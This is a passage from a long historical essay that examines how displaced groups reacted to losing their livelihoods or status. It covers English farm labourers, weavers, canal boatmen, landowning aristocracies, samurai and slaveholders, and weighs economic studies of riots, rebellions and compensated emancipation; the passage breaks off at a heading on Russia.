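The estimate is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so at 6.4 riots per machine they would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31. Each recorded machine probably represents several unrecorded ones, which helps to explain the high number per machine, but not why the total exceeds the actual number of riots. The margin of error is wide. At its lower end, about 3.2 riots per machine, threshing machines would account for roughly two-thirds of the riots, while the simpler comparison implies less than a tenth. The study is therefore good evidence that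 the machines caused riots, but their share of the unrest remains very uncertain.

Labourers had other grievances. The harvest had been poor, Irish immigrants were competing for work, and parish poor relief, which may have restrained protest, was under strain. News of revolutions in France and Belgium may have encouraged some rioters. A royal commission later examined 410 cases and blamed low wages and unemployment for 300 of them and agitators or beer shops for the other 110 (Aidt and Franck 2015, *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*).

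Labourers with other ways to support themselves seem to have rioted less. When Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. Even the nearer half included parishes up to 74 kilometres from a centre, a long move for a family but a possible one for a young man. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method was too weak for the smaller samples and they relied on simple comparisons instead.

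The army ended the riots, and special courts passed 252 death sentences. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), counted 19 executions and nearly 500 people transported to Australia.

### What the riots achieved

Hobsbawm and Rudé thought Swing was the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Many farmers raised wages that winter, although the increases did not last. Threshing machines did not return to the southern counties on the old scale for years. The evidence for this delay is mostly local reports, not counts of machines before and after. Caprettini and Voth also mention anecdotal signs that farmers held back from saving labour where they feared protest. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many men to employ that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of ploughing. Steam-powered threshing spread widely from the middle of the century, but the riots probably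 preserved some winter work for a decade or more.

The riots may also have helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832. The bill survived its second reading in March 1831 by one vote, and the government then called an election that became a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The average share of seats won by reformers, mainly Whigs, rose from 43 per cent in 1830 to 57 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots in their most cautious estimate, and all of it when they use other methods. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots took place, so they were not simply concentrated in areas that already favoured reform.

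Yet rural violence had not swayed members in the March vote, and even the influence of urban violence is uncertain. When Aidt and Franck tested urban violence alone, each additional 10,000 participants in a county made its members 24 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they also included petitions and peaceful agitation for reform.

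The two findings are compatible because one concerns members of Parliament and the other concerns voters. Most members spent the winter in London, far from the burning haystacks. Many voters were tenant farmers or lived in small market towns, and they could see the fires or knew the victims. The labourers had no votes and no representatives, but they could frighten neighbours who could vote.

In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) argue that landowners near the riots supported reform because it would help them suppress future riots, and doubt that fear of revolution was the reason. Riots, they say, forced property owners to pay for prosecutions and serve in volunteer cavalry, so they began to want professional police. The gentry had long opposed such a force because the king might use it against them. Reform made a police force seem safer by giving taxpayers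 firmer control over public spending and elections.

Some of Cox and colleagues' evidence comes from 119 towns that set up police forces after 1835. Towns where the authorities had caught at least one rioter within 10 kilometres spent about 35 per cent more per head on police than other towns, though the difference is only weakly significant. Cox and colleagues also studied the vote in November 1830 that brought down the Tory government, which its own supporters blamed for failing to restore order. Members for county seats were more likely to vote against the government if their county had more rioters. Rural violence apparently influenced some members in November, when the riots were at their height, even if it had no visible effect on the vote in March. But people's motives can't be inferred from police budgets or votes, and a frightened landowner might have wanted both concessions and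 more police.

The labourers gained little from the political change. The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, but gave farm labourers no vote. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. The labourers' violence probably increased the power of the middle classes, who then voted for the police.

### Weavers and machine-breakers on the continent

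The British government sent troops to defend machines, but French manufacturers could not always count on this protection. In 1789, as royal authority collapsed, crowds around Rouen destroyed several hundred spinning machines. In *The Path Not Taken* (2006), the historian Jeff Horn argued that French employers feared their workers for decades and mechanised more slowly as a result. If he is right, machine-breaking had a greater effect in France than in England because the French state was too weak to stop it. But war and expensive coal also held back French industry, and their effects are hard to separate from those of fear.

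The silk weavers of Lyon fought over pay. In October 1831 representatives of the weavers and of the merchants who bought their cloth agreed on minimum rates, with the local prefect's support. Many merchants then refused to pay them, and the government in Paris would not enforce the agreement. In November the weavers seized the city in fighting that killed well over a hundred people. An army of about 20,000 men retook it without a battle, and the government cancelled the rates. A second rising in 1834 was bloodier and also failed. In 1812 weavers in Glasgow had also been left with a pay agreement that nobody would enforce, but they responded with a strike.

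Piece rates fell for linen and cotton weavers in the Prussian province of Silesia as they competed with machine-made cloth. In June 1844 about 3,000 of them wrecked the houses and warehouses of local merchants. Troops shot eleven people dead, and the revolt ended within days.

### The towns along the Grand Canal

An economic change can also ruin whole towns. China's Grand Canal ran for nearly 1,800 kilometres between Hangzhou and Beijing. The government shipped grain collected as tax along it, and let the grain boats carry other goods duty-free. Towns along the route depended on this traffic, which employed boatmen, dockworkers, repairers and innkeepers.

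A flood broke the canal in 1825, and the next year the government tried sending the grain by sea, which proved faster and cheaper. Groups with a stake in the canal resisted the change, and opponents of sea transport warned that closing the canal would cause unrest. The canal reopened in 1827, and the government maintained it for at least another two decades, so people with influence delayed the change by resisting peacefully. Grain shipments ended after 1855, and much of the northern canal silted up. Linqing, the best-known canal city, had more than 200,000 people in the late eighteenth century and fewer than 50,000 by the early twentieth.

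Cao and Chen (2022), in *Rebel on the Canal*, tested whether the canal's abandonment led to rebellion. They used official Qing records to count 1,144 outbreaks in 575 counties from 1650 to 1911, then compared how rebellion changed after 1826 in the 73 counties on the canal and in the other counties. Rebellion became more common across the region, but it increased more along the canal. The additional increase equalled 117 per cent of the average level for all counties over the whole period.

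China had many other troubles in those years, including the Opium War and the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that lasted from 1851 to 1864. Cao and Chen give several reasons for attributing the increase in rebellions to the canal's decline. Before 1826, rebellions had not been rising faster in canal counties than in others. The additional rebellions came entirely from the northern stretch, which became almost unnavigable, while the southern stretch stayed in use. Counties along the Yangtze and the coast showed no similar increase. The result also holds if areas affected by the Taiping Rebellion are left out.

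Rebellion along the canal also rose in the decade after 1826, fell when traffic recovered, and rose again from the late 1840s as the government moved towards closing the route. The difference in rebellion between canal counties and the rest was greatest up to 1865 and narrowed from the 1870s. The effect was smaller in canal counties that also lay on a government courier road, which gave traders another route. Cao and Chen found no sign that weaker policing along the abandoned canal caused the rise in rebellion.

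It is less clear who the rebels were. Historians have linked unemployed boatmen to several risings and to the Green Gang, a criminal organisation that became powerful in Shanghai. By the late eighteenth century, the boatmen had an officially approved association with more than 50,000 registered members, so they could act together more easily than scattered weavers. But Cao and Chen have only indirect statistical evidence of the boatmen's role, and they call it suggestive.

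The size of the effect is also less certain than the headline figure implies. Most counties had no rebellion in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so Cao and Chen used a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero. *Logs with zeros?* (2022), a paper on statistical methods, proves that estimates of this kind depend on the units of measurement whenever the event under study changes how often the outcome is zero. In Cao and Chen's data, one of the paper's ten examples, counting rebellions per 100 million people instead of per million raises the estimate from 0.038 to 0.082.

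This does not overturn the finding that rebellion increased, which Cao and Chen also obtained from plain counts of rebellions. *Logs with zeros?* includes a simpler measure that does not depend on the units. After 1826, the chance of a canal county having at least one rebellion in a given year rose about one percentage point more than it did in other counties. That is large compared with the average of 0.0076 outbreaks per county per year, but it amounts to only about one more year with a rebellion per county per century.

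## Did landowners, samurai and officials give up their position peacefully?

Unlike weavers, farm labourers and boatmen, who had little say in government, landed nobles, samurai and Chinese degree-holders governed the countries in which they were losing their position. They could defend themselves with laws and armies long before they needed to riot, so a count of riots and rebellions misses much of their resistance.

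### Britain

In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Landed families held most seats in the House of Commons and almost all in the House of Lords. Their control had survived both the Reform Act of 1832 and the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which kept up the price of bread and the rents farmers could afford. The Conservative prime minister, Robert Peel, repealed them with the opposition's votes, while about two-thirds of his own party voted against him. He phased the duties out over three years and offered landowners cheap state loans to drain their fields.

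The dispute brought down Peel's government, but no landowner took up arms. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey argues that many landowners had by then invested in railways and other ventures, so they no longer depended entirely on grain. This supports Matthew Barnett's point that aristocrats had personal reasons to accept industry. The loss also came only about thirty years later, because foreign grain was expensive to transport until railways and steamships opened up the American prairies.

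The price of wheat then fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Farm rents fell by about a quarter on average, and by about 40 per cent in the main grain counties. Landowners could have demanded new tariffs, as their German counterparts did, but after 1884 most British men had the vote, and far more of them bought bread than grew wheat.

The historian David Cannadine, in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), describes how some landowners lost much more than others. Those who adapted best were mostly those who were already the richest. The Dukes of Westminster owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia, where rents rose as London grew. The Marquesses of Bute drew money from coal and from the docks at Cardiff. By the 1890s about a quarter of peers were company directors, and some families married into American fortunes. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough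 married Consuelo Vanderbilt, whose father settled $2.5 million in railway stock on the couple. A squire with 3,000 acres of Norfolk wheat had no such income and often had to let or sell his house.

Landowners kept political office for a generation after their rents began to fall. Lord Salisbury, one of the largest landowners in Britain, was prime minister until 1902. The decisive clash began in 1909, when the House of Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and large inheritances. The Liberal government won two elections the following year and obtained the king's promise to create hundreds of new peers if the Lords went on resisting. In August 1911 the Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114. Even the 114, who were willing to see the king create the new peers, resisted by voting and not by force. The Parliament Act took away the Lords' veto over taxation and let them delay most other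 bills for only two years.

After the First World War many landowners sold their land, because prices were high and the top rate of death duty had risen from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though later research suggests a much lower figure. Most of the buyers were tenants, and the share of farmland in England and Wales owned by the people farming it rose from about 11 per cent in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1927. When Parliament nationalised coal royalties in 1938, it paid the owners about £66 million in compensation.

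### Ireland and the limits of British restraint

Irish landlords faced organised tenants who, from 1879, withheld rent, boycotted their opponents and sometimes killed them. Under a 1903 act of Parliament, the government lent tenants the money to buy the land and paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus on top of the price, and most landlords sold.

Payment could not settle the dispute over Irish self-government, because it could not guarantee how a parliament in Dublin would treat the Protestant minority. The Lords had vetoed self-government in 1893, but after the Parliament Act of 1911 they could only delay it. By 1914 its opponents in Ulster had raised a force of about 90,000 volunteers and smuggled in some 25,000 rifles. Lord Willoughby de Broke, who had led the peers opposed to the Act, organised support for the volunteers in England, and the Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, said he could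 imagine no length of resistance that he would not support. In March 1914 nearly 60 army officers at the Curragh camp said they would accept dismissal rather than march on Ulster. The outbreak of the First World War then postponed the question.

Most of the volunteers were farmers and workers who feared rule by a Catholic majority, so this was not a landlords' revolt over rent. But part of the British aristocracy supported armed defiance as soon as it lost its legal veto and while it still had supporters in the army. This fits the prediction that declining groups fight before they become weak. The landlords of southern Ireland, who were already weak, hardly resisted. Between 1920 and 1923 republicans burned about 275 of their country houses, and many of the owners left.

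### Prussia and Germany

The Junkers, the noble owners of grain estates east of the river Elbe, faced the same cheap American wheat. They had more power over the state than British landowners did, and used it to pass the loss on to others. Germany introduced a grain tariff in 1879 and had raised it fivefold by 1887. When a later chancellor reduced it, in 1893 landowners founded the Agrarian League, which recruited hundreds of thousands of farmers and helped get the tariff raised again in 1902.

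The voting system in Prussia, the largest German state, also protected them. It sorted voters into three classes, each of which paid a third of all direct taxes and chose a third of the electors. The few rich men in the top class therefore had as much influence as the great majority in the bottom one. In 1908 the Social Democrats won nearly a quarter of the votes but only seven of the 443 seats. The Conservatives blocked every serious reform until the last weeks of the First World War.

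The revolution of November 1918 gave men and women equal votes. The Junkers lost their legal privileges but kept their estates, and very few fought to save the monarchy. In March 1920, however, many eastern landowners welcomed a coup in which army officers and a former Prussian official seized Berlin, though a general strike ended it within days. In 1932 and 1933 the landowners' lobby helped turn President Paul von Hindenburg, who owned an estate himself, against two chancellors who seemed to threaten its interests. Hindenburg then appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. Historians disagree about how much the lobby mattered, because Germany also had some six million unemployed and the Nazis were already the largest party. In 1945 the Soviet occupiers took all estates of more than 100 hectares without compensation, and the Junkers from lands that passed to Poland and the Soviet Union fled or were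 driven out.

The Junkers resisted losing their position, but almost never by armed revolt. For forty years they kept it by controlling the state, and when they lost that control, many supported people who promised to abolish elections.

### Do strong conservative parties make the difference?

The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt compared Britain and Germany in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017). He told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that nearly every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe was highly unequal and had a repressive state, so these conditions cannot explain why only some became stable democracies. He attributes the difference to the strength of the parties that defended the old elite. According to the Harvard Gazette's summary (2018), rich and powerful people will concede reforms if they can help to write the rules of competition and believe their stake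 in the new system is large enough to keep them in power. Britain, the Scandinavian countries, Belgium and the Netherlands had strong conservative parties, while those in Germany, Spain and Italy were weak, divided or corrupt.

The British Conservatives had local branches, paid organisers and the Primrose League, a social club with more than a million members where aristocrats entertained shopkeepers. They won three of the four general elections between 1886 and 1900 on a wide franchise, so landowners knew their party could win again after a defeat. The German Conservatives relied on officials and landlords to deliver rural votes and on the Agrarian League to campaign. They had little practice at winning free elections and little control over their own extremists. In 1928 the newspaper owner Alfred Hugenberg took over their successor party and led it into an alliance with the Nazis.

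The argument is one answer to the commitment problem, because landowners do not have to trust the next government's promises if they have a good chance of being part of it.

Causation may also run the other way. British landowners with money in coal and railways had less to fear from ordinary voters, which may have made them more willing to build a party that appealed to those voters. A strong party can also be used against democracy. Ross (2018), in *On Unsettled Democratization*, reviewed Ziblatt's book alongside James Retallack's *Red Saxony*, a history of elections in the German kingdom of Saxony. Conservatives there fought elections energetically, and in 1896 they used their majority to introduce a class-based franchise, under which the Social Democrats lost all their seats in the state parliament within a few years. Bonar Law's support for Ulster also fits the theory poorly, since he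 led the sort of party that Ziblatt credits with keeping the peace.

### Japan

The samurai were hereditary warriors who had become officials during more than two centuries of peace. Most owned no land and lived on stipends from their lords, measured in rice. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, puts the class at about 400,000 households, nearly 5 per cent of the population.

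The samurai's decline began with a civil war among themselves. In 1868 lower-ranking samurai from a few south-western domains, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun, whose family had ruled since 1603. The new government cut the family's lands from a yield of 4 million koku of rice to 700,000 (a koku is about 180 litres). The last stage of the war was fought in the northern port of Hakodate. The historian Ishii Takashi, cited in Fuchinoue's (淵ノ上) study of how Japan ended its civil wars, *日本の内戦後平和構築における経済的側面*, described it as an early samurai revolt by retainers who had lost their incomes because of the land cut.

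The new rulers then dismantled their own class in stages. In 1871, after gathering an army in the capital, they announced the abolition of the domains, and every lord accepted. According to Yamada, more than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, so many lords were glad to give them up. The lords also received pensions and places in a new peerage.

Conscription ended the samurai's monopoly on military service in 1873. That year the government invited samurai with smaller stipends to exchange them for a payment worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, and in 1874 it extended the offer to the rest. Some were eager to accept. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes Abei Iwane, a former samurai in Fukushima who wrote furious letters to the governor because local officials would not let him give up his stipend. He thought unearned income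 was unfair to other classes and bad for the samurai themselves. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the samurai in his area agreed to the exchange. Fuchinoue puts the national figure at 24 per cent, but in Kagoshima, the heart of the old Satsuma domain, only 25 people took part.

In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds. People with larger stipends received bonds worth fewer years of income, at a lower interest rate. Multiplying the number of years by the interest rate gives the share of the old income that the interest replaced.

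| Annual stipend | Value of bonds, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Share of income replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 yen or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 yen | 6.5 | 5% | 32.5% |
| 1,000 to 2,500 yen | 7.5 | 5% | 37.5% |
| Smallest stipends | 14 | 7% | 98% |
| Special terms for Kagoshima | 10 | 10% | 100% |

The people who lost three-quarters of their income were therefore great lords, who could afford it. The poorest kept nearly all of theirs, but earlier cuts had left them with very little. Abei's stipend was 16 koku, whereas his father had received 65. Interest averaged about 40 yen a year for each former samurai, which Yamada finds was too little for most households to live on. Basco and Tang (2023) estimate in *The Samurai Bond* that all the bonds and cash, including the earlier voluntary payments, were worth 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income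 in 1876. The government had redeemed all the compulsory bonds by 1906, as it had promised, but high inflation in the first few years reduced their real value.

The first rising came in Saga in February 1874, before the exchange was compulsory. One group of rebels wanted a war with Korea that the government had refused to fight, and another resented the loss of the samurai's military role. In March 1876 the government banned the wearing of swords. That October, about 170 men in Kumamoto attacked the garrison and the homes of officials to protest the ban and Western customs generally. Smaller revolts followed in Akizuki and Hagi within days. The army put down each revolt separately.

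The Satsuma Rebellion, from February to September 1877, was far larger. More than 30,000 former samurai joined an army under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution who had left the government in 1873. That is about one rebel for every thirteen samurai households in Japan. The proportion was much higher in Kagoshima, since the government later recorded only about 45,000 stipend-holders there. The army failed to take Kumamoto castle, retreated for months from a largely conscript force, and surrendered after Saigō killed himself.

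In December 1876, two months before the revolt, the government offered Kagoshima's samurai bonds that would replace their whole stipends, the best terms in the country. If loss of income had been the main cause of the revolt, Kagoshima should have been among the last places to rebel. Fuchinoue thinks the special terms show how discontented the samurai there already were. He adds that the rebels never named the stipends as their cause, but that warriors could hardly have admitted to fighting for money. They said they wanted to question the government about a plot to murder Saigō.

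Loss of power explains more of the Satsuma revolt. Satsuma samurai still ran their own province, with their own officials and military schools. In January 1877 the government sent a ship to remove the munitions stored there, but Saigō's followers seized them. They had reason to fight before the government could disarm them. The bonds they had been promised could not yet be issued, because officials did not complete the necessary records until 1878.

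Yamada argues that most samurai did not rebel because the government had hired the men who might have led them. About 30 per cent of former samurai found work with the new state, and they initially held nearly 80 per cent of public-sector jobs. Others became teachers or borrowed from the state to start businesses, but only 46 per cent of 342 state-backed ventures in one survey ended with a clear financial gain. Loyalty to the old domains also made it hard for rebels in different provinces to act together.

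This explanation fits potential leaders better than the 70 per cent who got no government post. Many of them had lost income and gained nothing, yet did not rebel. They may have expected a rebellion to fail, especially after those of 1874 and 1876 had failed. The government also made surrender easier. In August 1877, while the war was still going on, it announced that nobody would forfeit bonds for offences committed since January, which protected Saigō's men but not the earlier rebels. Japan has had no civil war since, though discontented samurai assassinated the minister Ōkubo Toshimichi in 1878 and others turned to campaigning for an elected parliament.

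### China

China chose its officials by examination for more than 1,300 years. Men who passed the entry-level test joined the gentry. They were exempt from corporal punishment and some taxes, and they earned money by teaching and managing local affairs. About two million men took the test each round, competing for around 30,000 places. In January 1904 the government approved a plan to phase out the examination system over ten years, but in September 1905 it abolished all the examinations at once. Reformers blamed the examinations for China's weakness, and Japan had just defeated Russia with an army of men educated in modern schools.

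Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, tested whether prefectures that lost more openings produced more revolutionaries. Each prefecture had a fixed quota of successful exam candidates that took little account of population, so candidates in some prefectures had far better chances than in others. An earlier version, Bai and Jia (2015), compared 262 prefectures using the home towns of 1,277 people who joined revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906. Before the exam was abolished, prefectures with large quotas per head were no more likely than others to produce revolutionaries. Afterwards, a prefecture with twice the quota per head was about 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce at least one in a given year, compared with an average of 16 per cent. It was also about five points more likely to have an early uprising in the revolution of 1911, compared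 with an average of 15 per cent.

High-quota prefectures were no more likely to have taken part in the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, whose participants were mostly landless peasants, which suggests that these prefectures weren't simply more rebellious. Bai and Jia's main result also held when they used the number of small rivers to predict quotas. Officials tended to draw counties around rivers, and each county had its own quota.

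The timing of recruitment is harder to interpret because the largest revolutionary organisation was founded in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition, which leaves little earlier recruitment to compare with. There were also only 1,277 known revolutionaries in a country with two million candidates, so even if the abolition drove some men to revolution, nearly all of those who lost their chance stayed out of these groups.

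Bai and Jia found that the effect came mainly from men who had hoped to enter the elite, which fits theories that a surplus of would-be elites causes unrest. Existing degree-holders kept their status and could more easily afford to send their sons to study abroad, which the new system rewarded. The number of higher degree-holders or senior officials from a prefecture did not explain how many revolutionaries it produced. But not all gentry were passive. *The Making of Bad Gentry* links the abolition to more protests against local elites, who no longer had to behave well to qualify for promotion. When army units in Wuchang mutinied in October 1911, gentry in many provincial assemblies helped declare their provinces independent.

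The ruling Manchu dynasty gave up the throne in February 1912 in return for a written settlement that let the boy emperor keep his title and palace and promised him 4 million Chinese dollars a year from the new republic. The republic paid irregularly, and in 1924 a warlord drove him out of the palace. Many Manchus had no chance to bargain. In Xi'an in 1911, rebels killed thousands of people in the Manchu garrison, a community of hereditary soldiers and their families who lived on state stipends, much as the samurai had.

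### How well the aristocratic example survives

The claim that these groups accepted their displacement holds up better for individuals than for whole transitions. Most British peers, Junkers, samurai and Chinese degree-holders never took up arms to keep their position, and only a small minority of Japan's samurai joined even the Satsuma Rebellion. But Japan had two civil wars in ten years, Britain came close to one over Ireland, and imperial China ended in revolution. The Junkers held on to the state for as long as they could and many then turned against democracy, which was neither revolt nor accommodation.

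Conditions in Britain also made a peaceful decline unusually likely. Landowners lost income over decades to competition from distant farmers, whom they could not fight. The richest had other wealth, landowners could sell their land, and a party they largely controlled kept returning to office. The Junkers had some of these advantages and the samurai had very few.

Four well-known countries are not a representative sample of declining elites, but they do show that Beren Millidge was right to allow for violent cases, which the popular version leaves out. Elites who gave up their land without a fight also did so on very different terms. An English duke who sold his farms to his tenants in 1919 was paid for them, while a Junker who lost his to the Red Army's administrators in 1945 was not.

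## How did slaveholders and serf owners respond to emancipation?

Governments across Europe and the Americas abolished slavery and serfdom during the nineteenth century. Owners in the British colonies accepted compensation, while those in the American South went to war. Brazilian owners received no compensation but mostly did not fight. Russian nobles gave up their serfs but influenced the terms in their own favour. Emancipation was a political decision, often made while forced labour was still profitable, so economic change did not displace these owners as it did landlords facing cheap American wheat. The comparison is still useful because the owners had similar property at stake and behaved so differently.

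### The British colonies

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but left about 700,000 people enslaved in the British West Indies. The planters' lobby in London, the West India Interest, held off emancipation for the next quarter of a century. In the 1820s the British government asked the colonial assemblies to improve the treatment of enslaved people. The assemblies refused because they saw the request as a step towards abolition, according to *Planning for the Bicentenary of the Abolition of Slavery and African Emancipation* (Bennett and Dawkins, 2023).

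The lobby then lost much of its strength within about a year. At Christmas 1831 some 60,000 enslaved people rose in Jamaica, and reports of the reprisals led to calls in the Commons for immediate emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832 removed most of the tiny boroughs where planters had placed their allies. At the next election, more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won seats (Baker, 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*).

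The planters still had enough influence to obtain compensation. The Act of 1833 gave them £20 million, about 40 per cent of that year's government spending. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin, 1973) estimates this at about a twentieth of national product. The Act immediately freed only children under six. Everyone else had to work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, although the system ended early, in August 1838. Contemporaries valued the compensation, including the apprentices' labour, at about £47 million, of which the labour made up £27 million. By that estimate, enslaved people provided more than half of their owners' compensation, and they received none themselves.

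Not all the owners were peaceful. In 1831 white Jamaicans held public meetings where they talked of leaving the empire to join the United States, and after enslaved people revolted that Christmas, white mobs wrecked more than a dozen chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt. But enslaved Jamaicans outnumbered white ones by more than ten to one. The planters needed British troops to put down revolts and British tariffs to protect their sugar, and would have lost both by fighting for independence. Many owners lived in Britain, and these absentees claimed almost half of the £20 million in compensation. The money probably did more to win the consent of the owners' lobby in Parliament than to prevent a war in the islands, because the planters were too weak to fight one.

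### Secession in the United States

American slaveholders were getting richer before emancipation. Ransom, in a survey of the economics of the Civil War, puts the market value of enslaved people at about $300 million in 1805 and close to $3 billion in 1860, when they were worth roughly as much as all the farmland and farm buildings in the South. Their prices rose about 5 per cent a year during the 1850s, after inflation. In the seven main cotton states, slavery provided about 31 per cent of white people's income.

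Slaveholders were losing control of the federal government. Free and slave states had equal numbers of senators until 1850, but by 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. That November Abraham Lincoln won the presidency with about 40 per cent of the popular vote and no electoral votes from any slave state. He promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but to stop it spreading into the western territories. Slaveholders feared that every new free state would add to the majority against them, and that one day there might be enough free states to abolish slavery by amending the Constitution. The historian James Huston, whom Ransom cites, argues that they were right to expect an eventual attack on their property rights.

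This was a commitment problem, since Lincoln's party could promise restraint in 1861 but could not bind the stronger majorities of later years. In March 1861 Congress tried to provide a guarantee by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred Congress from ever abolishing slavery in the states, but none of the states that had already seceded came back.

The timing also suggests that slaveholders feared future weakness. Seven states seceded before Lincoln took office, without waiting for a hostile law, while they still had considerable power to obstruct legislation. In 1860 southern opposition had helped to defeat bills for free homesteads, a railway to the Pacific and a system of national banks. Congress passed all three by early 1863, once most southern members had left. These laws show how much the South had been able to block, but they don't prove that it was about to lose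 that power, because it gave the power up by seceding.

Economic decline does not explain secession. Delaware and Maryland, where slavery had been shrinking for decades, stayed in the Union. The first seven states to leave were the cotton states, where nearly half the population was enslaved. Four more followed after the fighting began, and in those states slavery provided 17 to 19 per cent of white income.

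Owners also cared about more than income. Econlib's *slavery compensation and the limits of economics* argues that Confederates wanted domination, and that no sum of money would have persuaded them to give it up. Its best evidence is that after the war white southerners used violence and then segregation laws to keep Black people subordinate, despite the economic cost. Secessionists had appealed to the same motive. An Alabama congressman sent to win over Delaware warned that the Republicans wanted "an equality of races in our midst", as Osborne recounts in *Alabama's secession commissioner warns Delaware of slave insurrection under Republican rule*. A hostile federal government threatened both white supremacy and the owners' wealth, so it is hard to say which mattered more to them.

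Fear of losing power explains secession better than it explains the war, which also required a northern government that refused to accept secession. Ransom cites the economist Gerald Gunderson's argument that Republicans could enforce limits on slavery only if the South stayed in the Union.

### What a buyout would have cost

Goldin estimated that buying the freedom of every enslaved person in 1860 would have cost $2.7 billion. If the government had paid in thirty-year bonds at 6 per cent interest, taxpayers would have owed about $195 million a year. That was $7.25 for each white American, or about 5 per cent of average income. Ransom notes that paying over 25 years would have tripled the federal government's annual spending.

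The war cost far more. *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War* (Goldin and Lewis, 1975) estimates the total at $6.7 billion, counting both sides' military spending, the property destroyed and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. A second estimate, which compares what Americans consumed up to 1909 with what they might have consumed without a war, is $14.7 billion, of which the South bore about 65 per cent.

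The higher figure is less certain because it assumes that the southern economy would have kept growing at its pre-war rate for half a century. It also includes, as a cost, up to $2 billion for work that freed people no longer did, although they presumably valued the time off. Under the assumptions least favourable to their argument, Goldin and Lewis still find a loss of about $10 billion. Branch points out in *Could Thomas Jefferson Have Ended Slavery?* that a buyout would have transferred wealth from some Americans to others, whereas the war destroyed it.

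Nobody in 1860 could choose between these totals. Few people foresaw a four-year war that would kill more than 600,000 soldiers. Northerners would have had to pay for most of the scheme, and Ransom finds that even those who wanted to end slavery were unwilling to pay. An earlier purchase would have been much cheaper. Branch estimates that the people enslaved in 1805 had a total market value of $223 million, and that freeing only children not yet born would have cost $16 million, though he thinks the political obstacles would probably still have been insurmountable.

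Lincoln tested compensated emancipation during the war in Delaware, which had not seceded and had only about 1,800 enslaved people. In November 1861 he drafted a bill under which the federal government would pay for gradual emancipation lasting until as late as 1893. Delaware Liberal (2008), quoting a history of Lincoln's views on race, gives the price as $500 a person, or about $900,000 for the state. The historian John Hope Franklin, quoted in Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation*, says Lincoln's allies found so much opposition that they never introduced the bill in the legislature. Very few white families in Delaware had money at stake. The main objection was that freed people would claim equal rights, which paying owners would not address.

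In July 1862 Lincoln made a similar appeal to congressmen from all the loyal slave states, who rejected it by 20 votes to 8. Civil War Months' *A Radical Change in Our Social System* (2022) reports that they expected the plan to cost nearly $500 million and doubted that government bonds would hold their value in wartime. They also thought the plan violated states' rights. One of them called the offer merely "the enunciation of a sentiment". The bill for these states allowed only $300 for each enslaved person, slightly less than half of what owners could have got in 1860.

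Owners in the District of Columbia accepted about $300 a person that year. Congress governed the District directly and freed the people enslaved there by law, so the owners could only choose whether to take the money. Delaware's owners were able to refuse compensated emancipation, and they did. In December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment freed everyone still enslaved in the state, and the owners received nothing.

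### Brazil

Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. A law of 1871 freed children born to enslaved mothers from then on, but let the mothers' owners use the children's labour until they were 21. The enslaved population fell from about 1.5 million in 1872 to about 720,000 in 1887. By then enslaved people were leaving the plantations of São Paulo in large numbers, and army officers had petitioned the crown not to make soldiers hunt them down. In May 1888 parliament abolished slavery immediately and without compensating owners. Only nine deputies voted against it, eight of them from the province of Rio de Janeiro.

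The planters were divided because some had an alternative to slave labor. Coffee growing was expanding in São Paulo, and the provincial government was paying the fares of European immigrants to work there. Many planters around Rio had exhausted soil, heavy debts and few assets apart from the people they enslaved. They demanded compensation, and when the government refused, some joined the republicans. They did not raise an army, and after the petition they had little reason to expect the existing army to fight for them.

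In November 1889 the army overthrew Brazil's emperor, almost without bloodshed. The historian Emília Viotti da Costa attributed the new republic to an alliance of discontented officers, urban professionals and São Paulo planters who wanted more power for their province. She disputed the older explanation that the monarchy fell because it had freed the slaves, arguing that abolition hurt mainly a group of planters who were already declining. The republican movement had begun in 1870, long before abolition, and officers had been quarrelling with the government over pay, promotion and discipline. Planters' anger probably mattered mainly because it left the emperor with few defenders. The republic did not compensate former owners, and in 1890 its finance minister ordered officials to burn the records of slave ownership, which made claims harder to prove.

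### Russia

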